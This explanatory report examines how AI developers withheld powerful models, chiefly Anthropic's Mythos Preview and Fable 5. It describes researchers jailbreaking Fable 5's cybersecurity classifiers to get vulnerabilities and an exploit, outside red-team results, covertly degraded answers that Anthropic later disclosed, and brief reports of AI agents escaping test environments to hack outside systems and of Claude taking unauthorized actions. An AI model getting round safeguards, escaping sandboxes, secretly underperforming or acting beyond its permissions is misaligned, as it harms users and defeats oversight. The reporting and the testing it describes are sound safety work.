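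Researchers found the paragraph in the 319-page document within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called it "appalling" to lose access to a work tool in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back, which would both advance the frontier and concentrate power.

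Anthropic quickly agreed to make the safeguards visible, telling Fortune by 10 June, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize". It revised the system card on 11 June. Requests that trigger these classifiers now go to an Opus model, as flagged requests do in the other three areas.

The secrecy mattered well beyond the tiny share of traffic affected. If a model may be secretly giving deliberately poor answers, an AI researcher has to wonder about every disappointing result, including results from tests of the model itself. Users who are told that a weaker model is answering can discount the answer or look elsewhere.

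The reversal didn't resolve Howard's complaint, because Anthropic kept the restriction. He objected to the limits on who may use the model for frontier research, as well as to users not being told. In one heading of the system card, Anthropic calls these limits "competitive use safeguards", a name that fits its stated worry about a race between developers and the critics' suspicions equally well.

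### The bypass reported in June

A few days after launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and issued the order that took both models offline. According to Anthropic, the researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

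The comparison makes that conclusion plausible, but it covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. A technique can produce more than its discoverers tried to get from it.

The classifier that Anthropic added afterwards blocks that one technique over 99% of the time, but this rate does not show how well it would block a new one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. However, the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

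The episode showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale with four criteria: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first criterion, given what the weaker models could do.

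### What changed after the relaunch

Since July, Anthropic has mostly loosened the safeguards, while the model underneath has become more capable.

| Date | Change to Fable | Change for vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology requests rerouted | None announced with the update |
| 1 September, version 5.1 | Searching source code for vulnerabilities allowed; fewer false alarms | Life sciences programme for Mythos 5.1, with a cybersecurity one to follow |
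| 9 November, version 5.2 | Lower price, $8 and $40 per million tokens | Both programmes expanded |

The August change relaxed the least precise of the launch safeguards. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". It said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Its researchers then rewrote the classifier's training rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or study biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not yet rely on Fable for their work.

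Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again shared the same weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

The main relaxation was that Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled binaries, the form in which computers run it. Anthropic reasoned that defenders usually have the source code of the programs they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. This distinction is sensible but imperfect, because attackers can also read the source code of open-source software, and some defenders need to examine binaries. The new safeguards also produced 60% fewer false alarms per session, according to Digital Pakistan, but they still fired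 more often than those on Opus 5.

Outside testers tried Fable 5.1 before its release. Trajectory Labs tested it for about 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests, and did not get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers did get one, but a second, less capable model had supplied the decisive steps. Gray Swan's automated attacker sent Fable 5.1 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful answers to two, both borderline. Fable 5.1 was about as hard for Anthropic's own automated attacker to break as Fable 5.

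Anthropic also sells the restricted model's abilities through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. Every business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it. Customers can't give Mythos 5.1 instructions of their own choosing through the product, so they get much of the model's defensive value and little of its offensive use.

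Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as the same underlying model. By then, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply for Mythos through the expanded programmes, whereas in April Anthropic had chosen the partners itself.

In version 5.2, the safeguards barely lower scores outside the protected fields. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives results for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. A table headed "Fable 5.2" includes Mythos's 76.3% on a hacking test, so readers could easily think the public product has a skill that its safeguards are meant to block.

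The gap between Fable and Mythos in cybersecurity has probably grown since June. Opus 4.8 still answers the hacking requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, although Anthropic has since released stronger Opus models. The company may have kept Opus 4.8 because it is much worse at writing exploits. It produced a working Firefox exploit in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. Mythos's success rate rose from 88.4% in June to 98.0% with version 5.1. Members of the public who ask Fable for an exploit therefore get, at best, the help that was available in June, while vetted users get a model that has improved with each version.

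## Did releasing Fable 5 break the statement about Mythos Preview?

Releasing Fable 5 did not break the April statement as Anthropic worded it. Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and it has not done so. In the same sentence, Anthropic said its goal was wide access to equally capable models. But many people concluded in April that the public would not get a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released one to the public in June.

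The sentence also stated only an intention, so strictly speaking Anthropic had made no promise to break, but this is a weak defence because people plan around what a company says it intends. A stricter test is to treat the sentence as a promise ("we will not make it generally available") and ask what "it" referred to.

### What became of Mythos Preview

Anthropic has replaced Mythos Preview but has not retired it. As of early December 2026, *Model deprecations*, the company's public page of model statuses, lists the model as "deprecated" since 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out. Anthropic uses that word for a model that still works but is no longer recommended. It normally sets a retirement date when it deprecates a model, but the entry for Mythos Preview reads "To be announced".

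Amazon sets its own schedule for Bedrock, its main service for running AI models. As of September, it still offered Mythos Preview on Bedrock as a gated research preview, from data centres in northern Virginia and Melbourne.

Anthropic has meanwhile moved its partners towards newer models. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. It said that Project Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access level. Anthropic named Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and future models for the programme, but not Mythos Preview.

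The model may therefore be retired without the public ever having used it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but that commitment doesn't cover Mythos Preview. It has also committed to preserving model weights for the long term, and hopes at some point to make past models "publicly available again". It's unclear whether that hope applies to a model that was never public. If Anthropic ever released Mythos Preview to everyone, it would be acting against the April sentence for the first time, though the model might be so outdated by then that its release would raise no concern.

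### Four readings of what Anthropic withheld

On the narrowest reading, Anthropic promised to withhold only Mythos Preview's weights. It would have broken that promise by letting any paying customer send requests to those weights, with or without classifiers. It has not done this. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls a new model.

It is less clear how new Mythos 5 is. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, calls it "the latest update for Mythos Preview". This could mean that Anthropic's engineers kept training the old weights, or only that one product replaced another. In either case the weights are different, so Anthropic would still have kept its promise.

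A promise that covered only the name would be even easier to keep. Anthropic would have broken it by selling something called Mythos Preview, or perhaps anything called Mythos, to anyone who wanted it. It has kept the Mythos name for models that only vetted customers can use directly. The nearest thing to an exception is Claude Security, a code-scanning product that now runs on Mythos 5.2.

Some journalists treated Fable 5 as the release of Mythos. 9to5Google's headline was *Claude Mythos goes public in new Fable 5 model*, and Futurism wrote that Anthropic had refused to release Mythos and was now ready to go public "with the model". They were wrong that it was the same product, but they had a point in disregarding the new name, because Anthropic chooses the names and a promise that covered only a name would protect nobody.

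If Anthropic instead promised to withhold any model about as good as Mythos Preview, it broke that promise, because Fable 5 is such a model and is generally available. But this reading doesn't fit the April sentence, in which Anthropic said that it wanted users to have Mythos-class models once it had made progress on safeguards.

Finally, Anthropic may have been withholding the model's dangerous uses, especially hacking into other people's computers. In that case, the statement would be broken if an ordinary user got hacking help that only a Mythos-class model can give. The known bypasses do not clearly provide such help. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when the classifiers were on and Anthropic did not try to evade them. Amazon's researchers got past the classifiers in June, but by Anthropic's comparison they obtained only what weaker public models could also produce.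 This conclusion is less secure than the others because a single effective new jailbreak could change it, without any decision by Anthropic.

Since September, the public has been able to use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that the model's underlying hacking skill matches or exceeds that of Mythos 5. Allowing these searches is consistent with Anthropic's April plan, which did not list them among the requests that public models would block. Fable 5.1 still doesn't write exploits for the public.

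### Did Anthropic reverse itself?

Anthropic says better safeguards changed the situation. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

The safeguards had improved since April, but little else had changed in favour of release. The new model was slightly better at hacking than the old one, and in late May most of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. Anthropic's case therefore depends almost entirely on how good the safeguards were.

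On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". On 9 June it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". The safeguards need not have changed much in that week, since the company had been improving them for a few months. Either it was too pessimistic on 2 June about work that was nearly finished, or it settled for something less than "highly robust". The second explanation has some support, because the British AI Security Institute was still testing at launch and, as Anthropic acknowledged, had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

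Anthropic also later described its condition as stricter than it had been. In June it said its earlier statement had expressed the hope of releasing Mythos-level capabilities so long as it had safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse". The April statement had required only "progress" on safeguards. Fable 5 easily met the April condition, but it is debatable whether it met the June version, because the British testers quickly got answers to individual hacking questions.

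Critics base their case on what people heard Anthropic say. Axios observed that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. TechRadar gave Barlow (2026), *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’*, a blunter alternative headline, which said Anthropic "spent months saying Mythos was too dangerous to release" and then launched a public version. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, placed the release in a six-month sequence from a 19,000-word essay of warnings to the government's shutdown order, and called the company's position "impossible".

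Anthropic's plan was clear in April to anyone who read the whole sentence, as Willison did on launch day. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, wrote that the model was "at first" not being released, and compared it with GPT-2, which OpenAI had delayed. But The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* that Anthropic "did not announce plans for a commercial release". That was correct for Mythos Preview itself, but someone who read only that sentence would not have learned that Anthropic hoped to sell equally capable models to everyone.

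Anthropic can't be blamed for every shortened account, and it repeated its goal in later announcements. The phrase "eventual goal" is harder to defend, because the release came only two months later, and even a reader who understood that a public version was coming could have expected longer to prepare. Anthropic did not speak of a general release in the near future until 22 May, so a hospital or bank scheduling its security repairs around the company's statements had 18 days' notice.

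Other critics doubted that Anthropic had ever meant to hold Mythos back. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the market research firm Forrester, said that "Anthropic was always going to ship Mythos" and pointed out that the company was close to going public. Nolan noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to do so just over a week before the launch.

This complaint conflicts with the charge of a reversal. If Anthropic always planned the release, it did not change its mind, and it did not hide the goal either, since it announced it in April. It is still reasonable to suspect that commercial pressure set the date, because Anthropic both wrote the condition for release and decided when it had met it. Penn's explanation does little to remove this suspicion, since the company would probably have given the same explanation whatever its reasons.

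In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson of the business newsletter Stratechery accepted that Mythos really was better at hacking and that the cautious start was justified, but he asked, "if Mythos is so dangerous, why even release Fable in the first place". Anthropic would reply that only a few kinds of request are dangerous, and that it can block those while allowing everything else. Thompson objects that people can jailbreak guardrails. The disagreement is therefore more about how well safeguards work than about what Anthropic said in April.

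### When does a changed model stop being the withheld one?

Anthropic's wording is part of the difficulty, but any promise to withhold "a model" is also hard to apply because developers constantly alter their models. Suppose a company promises to withhold a model called Heron because it can write exploits, then prepares four products, each further removed from the original. The table shows whether the promise would still stop the company from releasing each one.

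| Product | If the promise covers Heron's weights | If it covers Heron's level of capability | If it covers dangerous uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron behind a classifier that blocks hacking requests | Yes | Yes, if judged with the classifier off | Only if users can get past the classifier |
| Heron after further training to refuse such requests | No | Yes, if the ability is still there | Only if users can get past the refusals |
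| A smaller model trained on Heron's answers | No | Only if it is about as capable | Only if it has learned to write exploits |
| A more capable successor, trained from scratch | No | Yes | Yes, unless safeguards block those uses |

If the promise covers the name, the answer at every step depends on what the company decides to call the product.

The weights give the sharpest boundary, but even a trivial change to them would count as making a new model. The first product contains Heron unchanged, while the second has new weights, however slight its extra training. Weights can also change without training. Engineers often round them to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, which alters most of the numbers but usually has little effect on the answers. Few people would accept that a rounded copy of Heron was a different model for the purposes of the promise.

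The smaller model may share no weights with Heron, and whether it is dangerous depends largely on which of Heron's answers it learned from. It's probably harmless if the company trained it on Heron's translations, but training on Heron's exploits may have given it much of the skill that caused the worry. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and one reason Anthropic gives for blocking attempts to distil Fable 5 is that another developer could release the copied abilities without appropriate safeguards.

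The successor is the least closely related to Heron and potentially the most dangerous of the four. A promise that weakened as models became less like Heron would therefore stop applying when people had most reason to want it. The company withheld Heron because ordinary users could get working exploits from it, so at each step it's probably more useful to ask whether they still could than whether the model still counts as Heron.

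This approach makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company has kept its word. Anyone can look up a product's name, but finding out whether users can get exploits from it requires attacking the safeguards with skill and persistence, and a failed attack doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

Fable 5 combines two of the changes. It is a successor to Mythos Preview, or at least a heavily retrained version of it, and it runs behind classifiers, so people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether Anthropic had released "the model".

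### Wording that would have settled it

Anthropic could have avoided most of this argument by defining the withheld models by their capabilities and saying whether it might release a version with safeguards. It already uses a definition of this kind in its data-retention rules, where a "Covered Model" is a Claude model whose capabilities are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and create elevated risk if misused. Such a definition can cover retrained versions and successors, whatever they are called. But Anthropic decides which models qualify, so a public promise would need a criterion that outsiders could check, such as a score on a published test.

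A sentence that permitted safeguarded variants might have read:

> "We will not make Claude Mythos Preview, or any model that matches it on the exploit-writing tests published today, generally available until an outside tester has confirmed that safeguards block that ability."

A sentence that forbade them might have read:

> "Until 7 April 2028, we will not make generally available, under any name or with any safeguards, any model that matches Claude Mythos Preview on the exploit-writing tests published today when its safeguards are off."

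Both sentences would have let Anthropic give selected partners access, as it did through Project Glasswing. The permissive one would also have allowed the release of Fable 5, though perhaps not on 9 June, because the British institute had not finished its tests by then. The prohibition would have barred the release however good Fable 5's classifiers were, because the model with its safeguards off was better than Mythos Preview at writing Firefox exploits.

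## What happened to other models that developers held back?

Developers have withheld models since at least 2019, and the public has usually later gained access to something close to the withheld model. Sometimes the developer released the model itself after a few months. In other cases, it offered a limited product built on the model or released a successor.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word. When it announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, it wrote, "we are not releasing the trained model". It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. "Releasing" meant publishing the weights, since OpenAI did not yet have a service that let customers use its models.

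OpenAI published a much smaller version instead and said it would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It set no condition for releasing the rest. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", although The Decoder and many others attribute it to OpenAI.

In May OpenAI changed its plan to what it called a staged release, in which it published larger and larger versions.

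| Date in 2019 | Number of weights in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for evidence of harm and gave some outside researchers early access to the larger versions. It reported the results when it released the full model. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the 774-million-parameter version. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on without other checks. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

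That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI had the full model during those nine months. But in August 2019 two computer science graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Anyone could then download a model of the same size for more than two months before OpenAI's final release, so withholding the original during that time gave the public very little protection.

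Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, argued at the time that a staged release of GPT-2 would not help much because the model was too easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. According to The Decoder, most developers instead tested their models, added safeguards and released them. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the next model in the series, as a hosted service, so it could give people access and later revoke it.

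### Speech and video models, 2023 and 2024

Developers remained more cautious about models that imitate particular people. In three announcements from this period, they nearly ruled out a release, at least for the time being.

In June 2023, Meta described Voicebox, a model that could copy the style of a voice from a two-second recording. Meta said it was not making the model or its code publicly available "at this time" because of the risk of misuse, and it named no condition for releasing them later.

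In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a model that could clone a voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI was worried about impersonation in an election year and let only a small group of partners use the model. It said their tests would help it decide "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale", which left open the possibility that it would never do so.

Microsoft's researchers used the strongest wording, in April 2024, about VASA-1, a model that turns one photograph and a sound recording into a video of the person talking. They wrote that they had "no plans to release an online demo, API, product" or further technical details until they were "certain that the technology will be used responsibly". An API lets other programs use the model. Taken literally, this condition would keep VASA-1 from ever being released, because nobody can be certain how strangers will use a technology.

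Microsoft put VASA-1 into a product in 2025. Copilot Portraits, an experimental feature, gave the company's chatbot an animated face. Microsoft was presumably still not certain that people would use the technology responsibly, but it limited users to a set of stylised portraits, so they could not animate a photograph of a real person and make that person appear to say things.

Voice Engine had followed the same pattern. When OpenAI announced it, the company was already using the model for the preset voices in ChatGPT and in its speech service for developers. Only the voice cloning was new, and TechCrunch reported a year later that OpenAI still had not released it. Meta followed Voicebox within six months with a successor, Audiobox, which the public could try on a website. Meta added an inaudible watermark to the output and required anyone adding a voice to read aloud a prompt that changed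 every few moments, which made it hard to use a recording of somebody else.

These products resemble Claude Fable 5 in that the developer kept control of one ability and offered most of the rest. They were probably easier to secure. Users have little room to argue their way past a list of permitted faces or voices, whereas an attacker can reword a hacking request as often as they like to try to get past a classifier.

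### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed an internal model, labeled "Model 2", in a risk report in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report: "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." Anthropic gives a reason other than danger for not planning a release.

This is a weaker statement of intention than the sentence about Mythos Preview, because "currently" limits it to the day of writing. But it is also broader, because "externally" includes selected partners as well as the general public. Anthropic attached no condition or end date.

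When Axios asked about Model 2, Anthropic called it one of "many different exploratory versions" that it trains and evaluates without intending to release them. Developers try out far more models than they sell, and a version may be too expensive to run or may exist only to test a training method. A headline that a company "won't release" a powerful model can therefore describe a routine engineering choice. The statement looked ominous only because Model 2 appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable product.

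The size of the improvement is hard to determine. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It was also less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. In the same report, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for raising its estimate, from "very low" to "low", of the risk that its models would act against its intentions in a high-stakes situation.

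Anthropic's staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, for tasks the models carry out largely on their own, and for generating data. So even though customers couldn't use Model 2, it could still speed up the development of models that Anthropic did intend to sell. An analyst quoted by Axios, who goes by ChrisGPT, argued that if other companies slow down and Anthropic doesn't pause internally, Anthropic will most likely reach human-level general AI first.

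It is unclear whether any later product derives from Model 2. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Mythos 5.2 in November. "Model 2" is only a label in a report, so a model derived from it would have a different name. A later model could also be connected indirectly, through training on data that Model 2 generated. Neither connection would conflict with Anthropic's statement, which was about releasing "this model".

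### Astra

OpenAI set a much clearer condition when it delayed Astra in August 2026. It told Axios that after internal tests of the upcoming model, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". "Critical" is the top risk level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would test the model further before any release and slow its development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

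OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had the capabilities described in the critical level, although it had not shown that Astra had them. This is the more cautious way to handle an uncertain test result. Developers who follow this approach will also have to act more often as models improve and older tests stop separating safe models from dangerous ones, the problem Anthropic reported with Model 2.

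OpenAI restricted its own staff as well. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, moved tests into isolated environments, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent that carries out tasks with little supervision. These internal limits went further than Anthropic's had in April with Mythos Preview, which was in wide internal use before the public heard of it. Axios suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

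One reason for the concern with internal security was that AI agents had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attacks. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

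No law or order forced the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. Two months earlier, by contrast, the government had asked for the limits on GPT-5.6.

OpenAI released Astra within about three months of its August announcement, which had delayed the model and described what the company had to do before a release. OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. By November, an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the strongest models the public could use, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it above Google's newest model.

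### Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google would withhold the model from the public "for now" and release it only to a limited group. The phrase "for now" implies that the restriction is temporary but doesn't specify what would end it, or when.

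By 28 October Google had a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which it also opened only to selected users. Artificial Analysis scored Carbon nine points above Argon on its general index of ability and ranked it first among all models. On 18 November Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which Artificial Analysis ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

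If that ranking included restricted models, as the October one had, Neon scored higher than Carbon and so higher than Argon. Google would then have released a better model within seven weeks of withholding its best one. It could still have had the same safety concerns, because a general index averages many skills, and Neon may have stronger safeguards or less of whatever ability worried Google about Argon. But the release would suggest that the public can learn little from a restriction on a named model about which capabilities will be available a few months later.

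### A model the public knows from its proofs

A developer can also publish a withheld model's output. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

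Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checked mathematics. Anyone can confirm those results without using the model or trusting OpenAI. Anthropic could not offer the same kind of check in April for Mythos Preview's security findings because most of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched.

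The proofs show what the model did on the problems OpenAI chose to publish, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it fails or what else it can do. Calling the model "unreleased" is not a promise to withhold it, and doesn't imply that OpenAI considered it dangerous.

### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay about slowing the development of AI. Within hours, news organisations were describing the company's decision in incompatible ways. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Ortutay of the Associated Press wrote that the company was delaying training. Eadicicco of CNN wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

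*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out several voluntary steps, four of which involved holding back a model in some way.

| Step | What Anthropic held back | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on security and alignment |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | No period given | Better misuse classifiers |
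| Internal limit | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | No period given | Further testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Waiting period | Use of each new model that advances the frontier in research on improving later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | The 14 days pass |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026), reproduces Amodei's paragraph about the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress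 by January".

In a separate passage, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", delaying some launches, "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". The six weeks do not apply to this pause, which had a different reason. The company had found that its classifiers did not meet the standard it thought more capable models required. Amodei did not name the models or give a date.

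*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the passage in full but treated the two decisions as one, reporting that Anthropic had delayed a model's public release to gain six more weeks for safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) correctly reported that Anthropic had pushed back training by at least six weeks, but presented this as a pause in the release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) distinguished the training delay from the paused launches.

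Anthropic planned to begin pretraining a new model in January, and pretraining alone takes weeks or months. Someone who read that a release was six weeks late would wrongly expect the new model that month. Models that Anthropic had already trained could come out before January or much later, depending on the classifiers.

The release pause also leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. Selected partners can still get a new model, as they did with Mythos Preview, and customers keep access to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched three weeks before the essay. The condition for release is firmer than April's "progress" on safeguards, because Anthropic now says its classifiers have fallen short of a standard. But Amodei did not say what the standard was, and Anthropic will judge when its classifiers meet it.

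Amodei mostly reported decisions Anthropic had already taken rather than making promises. He called them "steps which we hope to formalize over time", and until Anthropic does so, it can revise them as it likes. One statement, made in parentheses, sounds more like a commitment. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That depends on a change in the company's own beliefs, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

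The effect of the training delay is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagreed. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model predicts that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic will continue its research during the delay. The same model predicts a larger effect from the 14-day waiting period, which would set back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it as AI research sped up.

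These figures come from a forecasting model with very uncertain inputs, and Lifland counts only the delay to capabilities. Amodei's main reasons were to secure the weights and improve alignment, and six extra weeks could help with both even if they barely delayed dangerous models. Still, Lifland's point about capabilities seems right, since starting one training run later is a much smaller concession than stopping research.

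A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the "delay" might be part of Anthropic's normal cycle, because the company might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend its computing power on the later stages of training. Amodei's paragraph doesn't rule this out. The outside evaluators to whom Anthropic has given "employee-like access", including the testing organisation METR, are better placed than the public to find out. Nolan reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, which would be a large reorganisation to undertake just to disguise a normal cycle. Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

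Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described an earlier pause at the beginning of September. The incidents that led to it involved models that testers had deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards, and in one case an outside company's test environment had allowed internet access by mistake. OpenAI also announced a pause. Fortune (2026) quoted a popular commentator known as Roon, who welcomed both announcements and added, "Next time let's do it proactively". In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had undertaken the new delay "proactively".

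### The cases compared

None of the nine statements in the table below is a promise to withhold a model indefinitely. Microsoft's statement about VASA-1 comes closest, because its condition was impossible to meet if taken literally, but Microsoft put the technology into a product the following year. OpenAI's statement about Astra is the closest to a conditional commitment, because the company tied the delay to a rule it had already published. The others report a decision or a plan, some with a loose condition.

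Developers that used firmer wording did not withhold their models for longer. OpenAI's condition for releasing Astra was the clearest, and it released the model within about three months. It was much less definite about Voice Engine, and was still withholding that cloning tool a year later. With so few cases, this may be chance. It could also plausibly be that a developer that states a condition usually wants to release the model and is already working to meet the condition, while one that says only "no plans" may have little commercial interest in the model.

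| Model and date | Wording | Reason given | Condition or duration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | "we are not releasing the trained model" | Misuse of generated text | None; new discussion after six months | OpenAI published the full weights in November 2019 |
| Voicebox, June 2023 | Not publicly available "at this time" | Misuse | None | Meta opened a demo of a successor, Audiobox, the same year |
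| Voice Engine, March 2024 | To decide "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale" | Impersonation | Results of small tests | Preset voices on sale; cloning still withheld a year later |
| VASA-1, April 2024 | "no plans to release an online demo, API, product" | Impersonation | Certainty that people will use it responsibly | Microsoft used it in Copilot Portraits in 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available" | Skill at exploiting software flaws | None for this model | Still restricted; Fable 5, equally capable, went public in June |
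| Model 2, summer 2026 | "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally" | One of many exploratory versions | None | Heavy internal use; link to later products unclear |
| Astra, August 2026 | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Possible critical hacking ability | Until safeguards are in place | Public by November |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Withheld "for now", in AFP's words | Safety concerns | None | Google restricted a stronger model in October and released Gemini 4 Neon in November |
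| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | "paused the general release of new frontier models" | Classifiers below the required standard | Until the classifiers improve | Pause in force when Amodei wrote on 30 November |

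## Do developers' safety policies require them to withhold a model?

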